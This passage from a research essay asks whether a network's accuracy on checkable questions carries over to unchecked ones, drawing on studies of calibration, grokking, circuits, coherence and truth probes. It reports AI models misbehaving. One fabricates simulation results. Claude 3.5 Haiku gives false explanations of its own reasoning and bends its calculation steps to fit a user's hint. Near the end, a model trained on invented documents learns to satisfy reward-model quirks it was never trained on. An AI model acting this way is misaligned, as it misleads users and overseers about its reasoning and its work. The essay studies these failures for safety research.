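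Cremer and colleagues also found that the generator adapts to the inference network. When they trained it with an inference network that used bell curves, the generator's true posterior became more like a bell curve. So a network can match its target closely partly because the target has changed to fit the network. This could also happen in the 2025 version of the Scientist AI, where theories that are hard to calculate with tend to lose weight.

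### Posteriors that are too narrow

For a guardrail, false confidence is usually worse than needless doubt. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested for false confidence on seven problems, including the spread of an infection and the masses of colliding black holes. Each method received simulated data and returned a region that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. They repeated this with many datasets and counted how often the region contained the true value.

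Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Hermans and colleagues simulated the test data from the same model that the methods used, so the overconfidence came from the calculation, not from a wrong model. Overconfidence tended to be worse with fewer simulations, but running many simulations didn't guarantee reliable answers. Averaging five separately trained networks helped consistently, though the average could still be overconfident.

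Amortized networks tended to be less overconfident than methods that start afresh for each dataset, and they are much easier to test. One trained network can answer thousands of simulated cases, so the tests measure the same function that people will use on real data. This supports the shared-mechanism argument, because tests of a method that starts afresh each time measure only its general procedure.

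Even so, Hermans and colleagues point out that good average coverage guarantees nothing about a single posterior. Suppose a network's 95% regions contain the truth 96% of the time on 99% of datasets, and never on the remaining 1%. Its overall coverage is about 95%, as it should be. Simulation-based calibration also pools results over many cases, so it can miss these errors.

Delaunoy (2024) argues in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that wrongly ruling out a true hypothesis does more harm to science than failing to rule out a false one. The Scientist AI's epistemic caution reflects the same asymmetry. One of his remedies for overconfidence, *balancing*, adds a term to the training objective that discourages it, and the resulting networks were mostly close to calibrated or underconfident. For simulators too slow to provide much training data, he reduced overconfidence by using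 Bayesian neural networks with a prior designed for the purpose. Izmailov and colleagues' results on altered photographs are a reason not to expect the same benefit on unfamiliar data.

*BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, warns that a network's output can differ from the posterior its own model implies when real data differ from the training simulations. A slow sampling method would still target that posterior, even if the model is wrong. The network may instead return something that reflects its training data and architecture.

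Researchers can partly correct this drift without knowing the true answers. As in the river example, the priors and likelihoods fix the ratio between the posterior probabilities, so training can penalise a network that gets this ratio wrong. Kucharský, Mishra and Habermann (2025) found in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that training on real data in this way made networks more robust when the likelihood was available. But *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reports that applying such corrections to one task after another can make a network less accurate on earlier tasks, so its record from before a correction may no longer describe it.

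### Small networks that match Bayes' rule closely

The best evidence that a network can behave like a Bayesian reasoner comes from tasks where the exact posterior is known and there are too many possible cases to memorise. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on several such tasks.

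In one experiment, a secret rule pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner. The network is shown some pairs and has to predict the partner of a new symbol. If only two partners remain, the right answer is 50% for each. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible rules, and the researchers tested the network on 2,000 that it had not seen. On average, the network's uncertainty differed from the correct amount by 0.003 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

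Another task resembles following a river through an unreliable gauge for many days. A hidden state changes at random, and the network sees only symbols that depend on it. Every sequence has its own rules, which the network receives at the start. Agarwal and colleagues trained it on sequences of 20 steps and then tried longer ones. They also trained a version without attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier in the sequence, in its last two layers. The average errors, in bits, were:

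| Length of sequence | Full network | Version without late attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, as in training | 0.00008 | 0.0016 |
| 30 steps | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 50 steps | 0.029 | 1.79 |

The full network's error grew by a factor of almost 400, but it remained small and didn't jump when the sequences passed the training length. This suggests that the network had learned a rule for updating at each step. The other version was also very accurate at 20 steps, but at 50 steps its error was larger than the uncertainty of a coin toss. Someone who could check only 20-step sequences would have found both versions very accurate, even though only the full network stayed accurate on longer sequences.

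Success on one kind of inference is also weak evidence of success on another. In a comparison of network types, an older design, the LSTM, did about as well as the transformer on the secret pairs, with an error of 0.009 bits against the transformer's 0.007. It did much worse on the hidden states, with an error of 0.411 against 0.049.

These networks had only a few million parameters, and each learned a single narrow task from data that followed the true probabilities. The results show that networks can approximate a posterior evenly over a vast number of new cases, but not that a network trained on the world's text does so. Agarwal and colleagues also limit their claim to problems in which evidence accumulates step by step.

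### A narrow prior and a broad one

A network can also behave like a Bayesian with a prior that nobody intended. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers to predict an outcome from eight inputs. In each task, eight hidden weights determined the outcome, apart from some noise. The network saw up to 16 examples from one task and had to work out the pattern from them alone.

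The researchers varied the number of tasks in the training data. With up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like a Bayesian who believes that these are the only tasks. It did very well on new examples of the training tasks but badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, the best rule for someone who considers every possible set of weights. Extra data per task made the network keep more closely to the training tasks until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, extra data brought the network closer to ridge regression.

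Suppose every gauge in the training data is faulty on either 10% or 30% of days, and a new gauge is faulty on 20 of 100 test days. A reasoner who considers only those two rates, and thinks them equally likely at first, predicts a fault on 27% of future days. A reasoner who starts out thinking every possible rate is equally likely predicts 21%. If the new gauge is instead faulty on 200 of 1,000 days, the first reasoner becomes virtually certain that the rate is 30%, while the second predicts 20%.

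The narrow rule scores better in training because the familiar tasks are the only ones there. Raventós and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks did well on new tasks only because they departed from the optimum for their training data. Getting closer to a posterior helps with new questions only if its prior allows for them, which is one reason the Scientist AI needs such a broad class of theories.

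Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off. They describe a network's output as a weighted average,

output = w × M + (1 − w) × G,

where M is the prediction of the narrow, memorizing reasoner and G that of the broad, generalizing one. Training determines the weight w. The memorizing rule fits the training data better, but it takes more information to write down because it lists every task. Early in training, the preference for simple rules favours G. As evidence accumulates, the better fit of M can outweigh its length, and the network loses its ability to handle new tasks while its training score improves. More tasks make the list longer and delay the change.

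With three adjustable numbers in each setting, this account predicted the networks' outputs very well in regression, in classification and in guessing the contents of urns from a sample of balls. It also contradicts part of the earlier study, in which Raventós and colleagues reported that above the threshold, further training only brings a network closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, although they allow that the drift might never finish if the two rules give nearly the same answers. They also found that larger networks memorize more readily. Their analysis covers only sequences from the training tasks, so it doesn't yet predict what a partly switched network does on new tasks.

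A network that mixes the two rules in this way is not a single Bayesian reasoner. A Bayesian who started with half the weight on each rule would shift that weight as the gauge's record grew and end up close to the true rate of 20%. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, w depends on training, not on the examples in the prompt. With w at one half, the answer would approach 25%, the average of 30% and 20%, and stay there however long the record became.

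### Language models' answers compared with one another

Nobody can calculate the ideal posterior for a large language model's view of the world, so researchers test whether its answers are consistent with one another. One test uses the *martingale* property, which requires a Bayesian's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Before the day's reading, the office puts the probability of a high river at 20%. It expects a "high" reading on 28% of days, which would raise its probability to 71%. On the remaining 72%, it expects a "low" reading, which would reduce it to zero. The average is (0.28 × 0.71) + (0.72 × 0) ≈ 0.20, which equals the office's current probability.

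Falck, Wang and Holmes applied this idea to language models in 2024, in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) write in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that the models in that study violated exchangeability, the condition that the order of the evidence shouldn't matter when the order carries no information. The models tested are now several generations old.

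In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models on a requirement from the Scientist AI's design. The Predictor's direct answer to a question should agree with the answer it gets by averaging over a latent variable. None of the models had been through the Scientist AI's training, so the results are a baseline for that design, not a test of it.

One item concerns a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. Three sources report on the plant, and the prompt includes their track records. Each source is either careful or careless, but the model isn't told which. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

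0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that no answer could influence another. He then compared the direct answer with the sum calculated from the model's other answers. The difference, called the *residual*, is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

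Some items stated every probability, while others used phrases such as "usually". The simpler verbal items asked which of three faults a pump had. The hardest asked about a claim made of several linked statements, each with its own conflicting reports. The table gives the average size of the residual for all 90 latent-variable items and for these two groups. Its last column gives the direct answer's average error from the true probability when the residual was at most 0.1.

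| Model | All items | Verbal, one fault | Verbal, linked claims | Error when coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.34 |

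On pump and source problems that stated every number, no model's average residual was above 0.055. Vague wording alone added little to the residual for most models, but it added a lot when combined with several linked claims. For the two most coherent models, the overall average residual was less than two percentage points.

An average residual can come from unstable answers or from a lasting inconsistency. To tell these apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM and Gemini have the same average residual overall, but GLM's residuals mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would help. Part of Gemini's residuals persisted across wordings. Potash detected this persistent incoherence in four models, though it was very small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

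It also varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it. DeepSeek's answers were nearly exact on most items but consistently off on a few, so an average is misleading. In one problem about batteries, DeepSeek gave every component probability correctly, and these imply that 60.5% of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if all were charged slowly. When asked directly, it answered 67.35%, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. Its direct and indirect answers to this problem came from different calculations.

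Longer reasoning didn't make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording did, its residual wasn't reliably larger or smaller. The sample was small, with three wordings for only 57 of the latent-variable items, so the figures for individual groups are rough.

Filbry and colleagues found that coherence also depends on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They asked three models about future events and looked for contradictions, such as giving a film a higher chance of scoring at least 95% with critics than of scoring at least 90%. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, most models failed more than half the time on most types of contradiction. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4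 31B in one. The models could be fitting later answers to earlier ones. Consistency within a conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a single underlying set of beliefs than consistency across Potash's separate calls.

In another test, models had to identify a fictional protein from experimental results, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Their answers soon moved far from the exact posterior without step-by-step reasoning. In a simple version of the test, the newer models matched it almost perfectly when they reasoned first. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. Once Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

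The same weights can therefore produce good or bad Bayesian updates, depending on whether the model reasons at length or runs code. A track record in one of these modes doesn't establish accuracy in the others. The model did best when it wrote its own explicit inference engine and was given the likelihoods, which people who ask about a politician's motives can't supply.

### What coherence can establish

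Persistent incoherence proves that a model's answers don't all come from one posterior. Testers can look for it on unchecked queries too, because computing a residual takes only the model's own answers. The residual also sets a minimum for the error. If the direct answer and the sum differ by 0.5 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.25 or more. In every model Potash tested, larger residuals went with larger errors, and answers with a residual above 0.5 were on average two to five times as far from the truth as coherent ones. An operator could use residuals to decide which unchecked answers to reject, but not which of the two estimates to keep. Across all the latent-variable items, the sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time.

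Coherent answers are compatible with a single posterior, but they don't show that one internal mechanism produced them or that they are right. Suppose a model puts the chance that the textile plant closes, given that the newspaper is careless, at 0.60 instead of 0.374, and gets the other two components right. The sum is then 0.475. If the model also gives 0.475 when asked directly, its residual is zero, but its answer is 17 percentage points too high. The last column of the table shows that real models make errors of this kind, though on verbal items some of the error comes from how a model translates a word like "usually" into a number.

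The office with the wrong fault rate is also coherent. Its answers pass the martingale test, even though the river is high on only half as many days as the office believes. If a shared false assumption like this one caused the errors in the opening example, all 5,000 wrong answers could pass every test of coherence.

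## Whether networks use different internal mechanisms on familiar and novel inputs

Tests of coherence use only a model's answers, so they can't show how the network arrived at them. Several research groups have therefore compared the internal computations networks use on familiar inputs with those they use on new ones.

A *novel* query is unlike the ones in training, which doesn't make it an unchecked query. Some familiar kinds of question have answers nobody can check, and some novel questions are easy to check:

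| | People can check the answer | People can't check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of question | What is 36 + 59? | Why did this famous politician really resign? |
| Novel kind of question | What is the 40th number in a sequence somebody invented this morning? | How would governments respond to a weapon nobody has built? |

Experimenters need the right answers to score a network, so almost all the questions in these studies are checkable. The results are still relevant to questions nobody can check. Ordinary training can't correct answers about things nobody observes, and experimenters imitate this by keeping some questions out of training and scoring the answers afterwards. (The Scientist AI's training would be different, since it also scores answers about unobserved matters against priors and likelihoods.) But leaving questions out of training doesn't test whether a network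 treats a question differently because people can't check it, as a human simulator might.

### From memorized answers to a rule

Small networks sometimes memorize their training examples and learn a general rule only much later, which is called *grokking*. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule one such network had learned. The network, a small transformer, was trained on *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Their clock had 113 positions, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers, and they trained the network on 30% of them.

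The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those untrained pairs rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was adding numbers by rotation. On the 12-hour clock, 9 corresponds to an angle of 270° and 5 to 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents these angles by their sines and cosines and combines them with the formulas that schools teach for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b a score, which is a weighted total of terms of the form

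cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. One term isn't enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99, so the total clearly favours the right one.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five terms made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

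They also removed the five terms from earlier versions of the network to see how much each version relied on them for the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the answers came from memory. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network relied more and more on rotation, although its accuracy hardly changed on the training pairs or the others. Accuracy on the other pairs jumped only after a penalty on large weights had removed most of what the network had memorized.

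Somebody who could check only the training pairs would have seen perfect accuracy from early on, with no sign of the change of mechanism. They would have been wrong to trust the network on other pairs at 5,000 passes but right to do so at 20,000, because by then one circuit handled all the pairs.

A different training run may not produce the same circuit. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses simpler networks without attention, in which the circular representation also appears. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same sums. What researchers learn about one network's mechanism may therefore not apply to its successor, even if neither has made an error.

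### Facts in a chain and facts side by side

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied whether a transformer can combine facts without writing out the steps, a task they call *composition*. For example, a transformer that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to give the year Barack's wife was born.

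The researchers invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 facts in all, and set 2,000 of those facts aside. During training, the network saw all 40,000 facts individually but practised combining only the other 38,000.

After 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but at most 9% of new combinations of the practised facts. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of these new combinations right too. It got no combinations of the set-aside facts right, even after two million steps. Larger networks and larger datasets gave the same result.

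To find out why, Wang and colleagues ran the network on one question, replaced part of its internal state with the state from a slightly different question, and checked whether the answer changed. They also identified the words that internal states most resembled. The lower of the network's eight layers looked up Barack's wife and passed "Michelle" to the upper layers, which looked up her year of birth.

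The upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower layers, so they need their own copy of any fact used as a second step. Training produced that copy only for facts that appeared as second steps in the practice combinations. The facts that Wang and colleagues had set aside never did, so the upper layers had no copy of them. The network still completed the first step on these facts, correctly finding the person in the middle.

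The same layout explains why grokking happens. In one experiment, the training data contained about 274,000 combinations. A network that memorized everything would store these and the 40,000 single facts, about 314,000 items in all. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 items. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the circuit eventually, but it doesn't favour storing a second copy of a fact that no training combination uses.

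Wang and colleagues also trained networks on *comparison*, such as judging which of two people is older. They set aside 10% of the facts in the same way. After long training, the network was accurate on these facts as well as on the practised ones. It looks up both ages in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. Because neither lookup depends on the other, the network needs only one copy of each fact, and the set-aside facts are stored in the same place as all the others.

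A tester might check the composition network on every individual fact and on thousands of new combinations of practised facts. The network would score almost perfectly, and so would the comparison network. The tester would have no reason to expect one of the networks to fail completely on a group of questions that look just like the rest.

The composition network still uses the same mechanism when it fails. It takes the same first step, then needs a fact from a place where training never stored one. The sameness premise of the shared-mechanism argument is largely true here, but the carry-over premise is false. Anyone who knew where the network stores facts could have predicted the failure and suggested a remedy. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the network learned to combine the set-aside facts, though much more slowly than the practised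 ones.

A harder version of the comparison task is more encouraging for the shared-mechanism argument. The training data left out some people's ages and gave only a few comparisons between them and people whose ages it included. The network then compared pairs of people whose ages it had never seen, and got 99.3% right. It used the same circuit as before and had worked out most of the missing ages without being trained to. However, the training data determined the answer to every comparison in the test, whereas the log of gauge readings in the river example doesn't determine how often the river is high.

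### Right answers by another route

High accuracy on questions kept out of training doesn't guarantee that a network has the intended circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the composition task with networks whose layers share weights. In one version, the researchers added practice combinations that used every set-aside fact as the second step but not as the first. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking. But as far as their method could detect, the right answers no longer depended on identifying the person who links the two facts. They call this "fake" grokking.

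They then taught both kinds of network 2,000 new facts. A network with the two-step circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but it needed much more training to use one as the second step, even when its first step had found the right person. A network with the fake version memorized the new facts but didn't learn to combine them with old ones.

Two networks performed similarly on the original questions, including unseen ones, and the difference between them appeared only with new facts. This illustrates the objection that checked answers don't reveal how a network answers unchecked questions. He and colleagues found it in one network design with one kind of extra practice, and don't know how common it is.

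Their results also suggest that a network may not switch from memorizing to reasoning for all facts at once. In the shared-weight networks, the two-step path appeared early for practised facts, and further training gradually extended it to the others, so partway through training the same network used the path for some facts but not for others. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that their network mostly relied on memory before grokking.

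### Parts that large models reuse

Training a language model on ordinary text leaves researchers with much less control over which inputs are familiar. They can still ask whether two tasks use the same components. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Another is to name the colour of one object from a list. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that about 78% of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. (An attention head is a component that moves information from one word to another.)

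But the circuit can also change within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found a circuit for each of several variants of a task, then tested whether it accounted for the model's behaviour on another variant. Across 136 such pairs, the circuit often failed this test. In all three models tested, the Mary and John task had some variants whose circuits each failed on the other's variant. A failure means that something other than the tested circuit produced the model's answers, which may still have been right.

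Even when two tasks share components, those components may not be the ones that work out the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected attention heads using symbolic problems and found that they also affected answers to problems in ordinary language. Both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", so the shared heads might have been weighing the evidence or just producing the final word. Similarly, if a predictor answers every question with a probability, its checked and unchecked answers might share little more than the machinery for writing a number like "0.71".

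The most detailed evidence of reuse comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of *features*, many of which are active when the text involves a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, which shows how features influence other features and the answer. They then changed those features in the original model to test whether its output changed as the graph predicted. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes.

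To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which the model had to predict when a measurement that began at minute 6 would end. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication. The year before the first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

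This supports the sameness premise, since a record on plain sums tests a component that also works out dates. But the model must first recognise that the citation calls for addition and then supply the right numbers. If it mistakenly took 1962 as the starting year, it would add correctly and still get the wrong answer, 1998. As with the explicit inference engine, a good record on arithmetic doesn't show that the numbers going into it are right.

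Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they swapped the "opposite" features from the English prompt for "synonym" features, the model gave a synonym in each language. Feature overlap between languages was highest in the model's middle layers and greater than in a smaller model.

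A network's track record in English is therefore some evidence about its answers in French, including those nobody can check. The result also fits Bengio and colleagues' hope that translations help give a sentence a stable meaning, although a network could use the same mistaken meaning in every language.

Networks often use shared and separate mechanisms together. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a language model goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside the network, it answered "Sacramento". But the model also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips the state. The researchers found several paths like this for almost every prompt. A good record on well-known cities may depend partly on such shortcuts, which the model might not have for an obscure town.

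### Narrow rules and narrow weights

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found no single method in four language models that works for numbers of any size, as schoolbook addition does. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers carried out most of the arithmetic. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180.

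Each rule adds a little support for some answers, and the model gives the answer with the most support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results from 140 to 160, and a third supports results ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule applied to, and had less effect on other problems.

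The number of rules that apply to a problem doesn't show whether the model will get it right. Problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, but those neurons supported the right answer slightly less.

Whether two subtractions use the same mechanism depends on how finely one describes the mechanism. Both use the bag of heuristics, but 226 − 68 and 905 − 71 may have few neurons in common. A hundred correct results between 150 and 180 test the rule for that range but provide little evidence about the rules for results above 800. Testers can easily cover every range in arithmetic, but they can check judgments about people's motives only when those motives come to light. If a model also made these judgments by many narrow rules, the checks would leave some of the rules untested.

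Narrow rules can still be reused. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 works in many contexts. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied also process a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that processes numbers digit by digit might have learned something closer to the schoolbook method.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked at how widely a model uses different parts of its weights. They estimated how sharply the loss would rise, averaged over a large sample of text, if the weights changed in a given direction. A direction that many texts rely on has a large effect on this average, and one that only a few texts rely on has a small effect. They then removed the directions with the smallest effects from three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B. The table shows how much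 of its original accuracy the model kept:

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The model mostly retained common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the rarest kinds, such as who runs a company, fell by up to 78%. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether its arithmetic got worse because it had memorized sums or because exact calculation needs specialised weights.

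A single answer can depend on both kinds of weights. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

These results suggest that a model's record on checked questions is better evidence about unchecked answers that rely on reasoning than about those that rely on recall. Suppose somebody asks whether a company is hiding its losses. If the model reasons from accounts in the prompt, it relies mostly on weights that many other tasks also use, so its record on those tasks is relevant. If it has to remember an obscure fact about the company's director, it relies more on weights that the checked questions may never have tested.

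An answer that relies less on specialised weights isn't necessarily worse. Some logic scores rose after the edit, and the edited model solved a true-or-false problem that the original had got wrong. But when a model uses a different mechanism to answer a question, the old mechanism's track record isn't evidence for or against the answer, so trusting it requires a track record for the new mechanism or some other reason.

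### Explanations, hints and familiar names

After Claude 3.5 Haiku had added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Like a human simulator, the model gave the explanation a person would give, but the attribution graph showed the two parallel paths instead. An ordinary user can check the sum but not the explanation, which was wrong even though the question was simple and familiar. According to the researchers, models learn to explain their reasoning by imitating explanations in the training text, and they learn to add separately. A good record on sums therefore doesn't support the model's account of how it does them.

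In another case, a user asks the model to work through a calculation in steps and suggests a final answer. If one of the steps is the square root of 0.64, the model calculates it, and changing the user's suggestion doesn't change the result. If the step is the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly, it works backwards from the suggested answer. The user suggested 4, and the next step is to multiply by 5, so the model reports that the cosine is 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reported steps changed to match it.

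A calculator can check both problems, so the switch is related to difficulty, not to whether people can check the answer. But anyone who tested the model only on problems it could solve would conclude that it ignores hints. Unchecked questions may well include many that a model can't work out, and users often reveal what answer they expect. This is one artificial example, and the graphs don't explain why the model uses the hint.

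A model may also use different mechanisms for familiar and unfamiliar names when determining whether to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but responds that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him. Features for "can't answer" seem to be active by default, and features for known people and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random. Treating unfamiliar names separately is useful here because it prevents the model from guessing.

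The model can err when it doesn't have the answer but the name is familiar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were active, and strongly suppressing them eventually led the model to decline. It declined without any intervention when asked about a less well-known researcher.

Because this mechanism responds to familiarity, it could fail on unchecked queries in two ways. The model might confidently answer a question about a famous politician's private motives because the name is familiar, although nobody knows the answer. It might also fail to answer a question about which school an obscure official attended, although a public record could settle it. An operator who treats a confident answer as a sign of knowledge would be relying partly on how well known the person is. Bengio and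 colleagues want a Predictor that returns "unknown" when it can't deduce an answer. To show that it does, testers would need to ask it questions that include familiar names but that the evidence doesn't settle.

Training can also produce one mechanism for the behaviour it rewards and another for behaviour it never rewarded. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained on invented documents about *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd preferences, such as for recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to act on some of these preferences, including the one for chocolate. The model also started adding the extra verses, although it had not been trained to act on that preference.

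Features for the reward models' preferences were active in conversations on every subject. The main one was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. Suppressing these features reduced the probability of an extra verse in one poem from about 48% to 12%.

The chocolate answers had a different main cause. When a user asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly because of direct connections from features for cooking. Features for reward models' preferences contributed less, although suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". Researchers who traced only the strongest connections behind the chocolate answers would have found a strange habit about food, but could have missed the general tendency to satisfy reward models' preferences, which mattered most for behaviour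 that nobody had trained.

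## What interpretability would have to show

Case studies like these show that a network can use the same mechanism for some questions but not for others. Applying the shared-mechanism argument to a particular predictor requires evidence of *uniformity*, meaning that the mechanism behind its checked answers also produces its unchecked ones. Researchers could look for a common signal in the network's activations, change a value inside the network and see how the answer changes, or prove a theorem about its weights. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before it, but that evidence is harder to obtain.

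### Reading a signal for truth

To train a *linear probe* for truth, researchers give a network statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the activations h in one layer at the full stop, subtract the average μ, and search for a list of weights w so that

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (h − μ)))

fits the labels as well as possible. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the network itself doesn't change. If one direction separated true from false statements on every subject, the network would at least be recording truth in a common form.

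*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found encouraging signs of this in the larger Llama 2 models. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four," correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, so the first probes were not just detecting likely text.

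Many probes fail on sentences that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions, G and P:

activations ≈ topic average + t × G + t × p × P.

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe trained only on ordinary statements finds the direction G + P. True and false negated statements differ along G − P, so the probe's success on them depends on

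(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|².

If P is longer than G, this is negative, and the probe labels true negated statements false.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on statements about the locations of cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same form from layer 4 of 32 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they got nearly all the negated versions backwards, and they handled both forms only in the middle layers. Tests on ordinary statements alone would not have revealed that the early probes were tracking something other than truth.

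In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on a wider range of statements, which were true by definition, observation or logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ordinary ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others. The researchers also collected answers to science questions that the model changed after a user who claimed expertise gave a different answer. The probes could hardly distinguish these from answers the model did not change.

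| Probe trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers (Marks and Tegmark) | Spanish vocabulary | Over 95% correct |
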